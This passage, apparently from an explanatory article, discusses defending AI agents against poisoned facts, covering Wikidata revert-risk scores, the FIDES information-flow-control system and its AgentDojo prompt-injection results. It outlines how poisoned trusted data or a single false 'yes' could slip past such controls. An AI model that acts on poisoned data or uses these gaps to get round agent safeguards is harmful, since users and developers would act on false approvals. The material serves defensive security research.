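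Enterprise also includes the scores in the data it supplies, so a company that builds an agent on Wikidata could have the agent ignore recent edits with a high risk score. The company would need a rule for missing scores, because Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata [1 week]* makes them optional. If the model doesn't respond in time, the data goes out without a score. A score doesn't remove a false fact, so an exact query will still return it until someone reverses the edit.

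### Limiting what an agent does with unverified data

If some false facts will always get through, it makes sense to limit the damage an agent can do by acting on them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. In the simplest scheme, the label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money, a separate program checks the labels. It blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced it, regardless of the language model's output.

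This rule, if applied strictly, would stop an agent from doing much after reading a single web page. The FIDES system therefore hides untrusted data from the main model and gives it only a placeholder, which the model can pass to other tools. If the main model needs something from the hidden text, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns the result.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt-injection attacks. Without the rules, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With the rules switched on, no attack got an agent to break them, but the ordinary agent's completion rate on the messaging tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. FIDES completed 47.6% of those tasks under the same rules.

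Oracle Poisoning supplies false facts instead of hidden instructions. Costa and colleagues give a company's internal database as an example of a trusted source, and a poisoned code graph labeled as trusted would pass every check. To avoid this, the owner would have to treat the graph as untrusted or use the paper's more detailed labels, which list everyone who could have written the data. If users share a session that can write to the graph, that list would include all of them.

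Costa and colleagues also suggest that a rule could let an agent act on untrusted data once the data has been reduced to a yes or no, because a single word can hardly carry hidden instructions. But in Oracle Poisoning, the attacker needs only one false "yes" to the question of whether a program is safe. FIDES, as tested, also doesn't check what the agent tells its user, so a developer could still read the false answer and act on it.

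Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues mention this approach as a possible complement to their own proposals but didn't test it. It would fit well with signed provenance, which could supply the labels. An agent might then describe an unsigned function to a developer, with a warning, but be unable to use that function as a reason to approve a software release.
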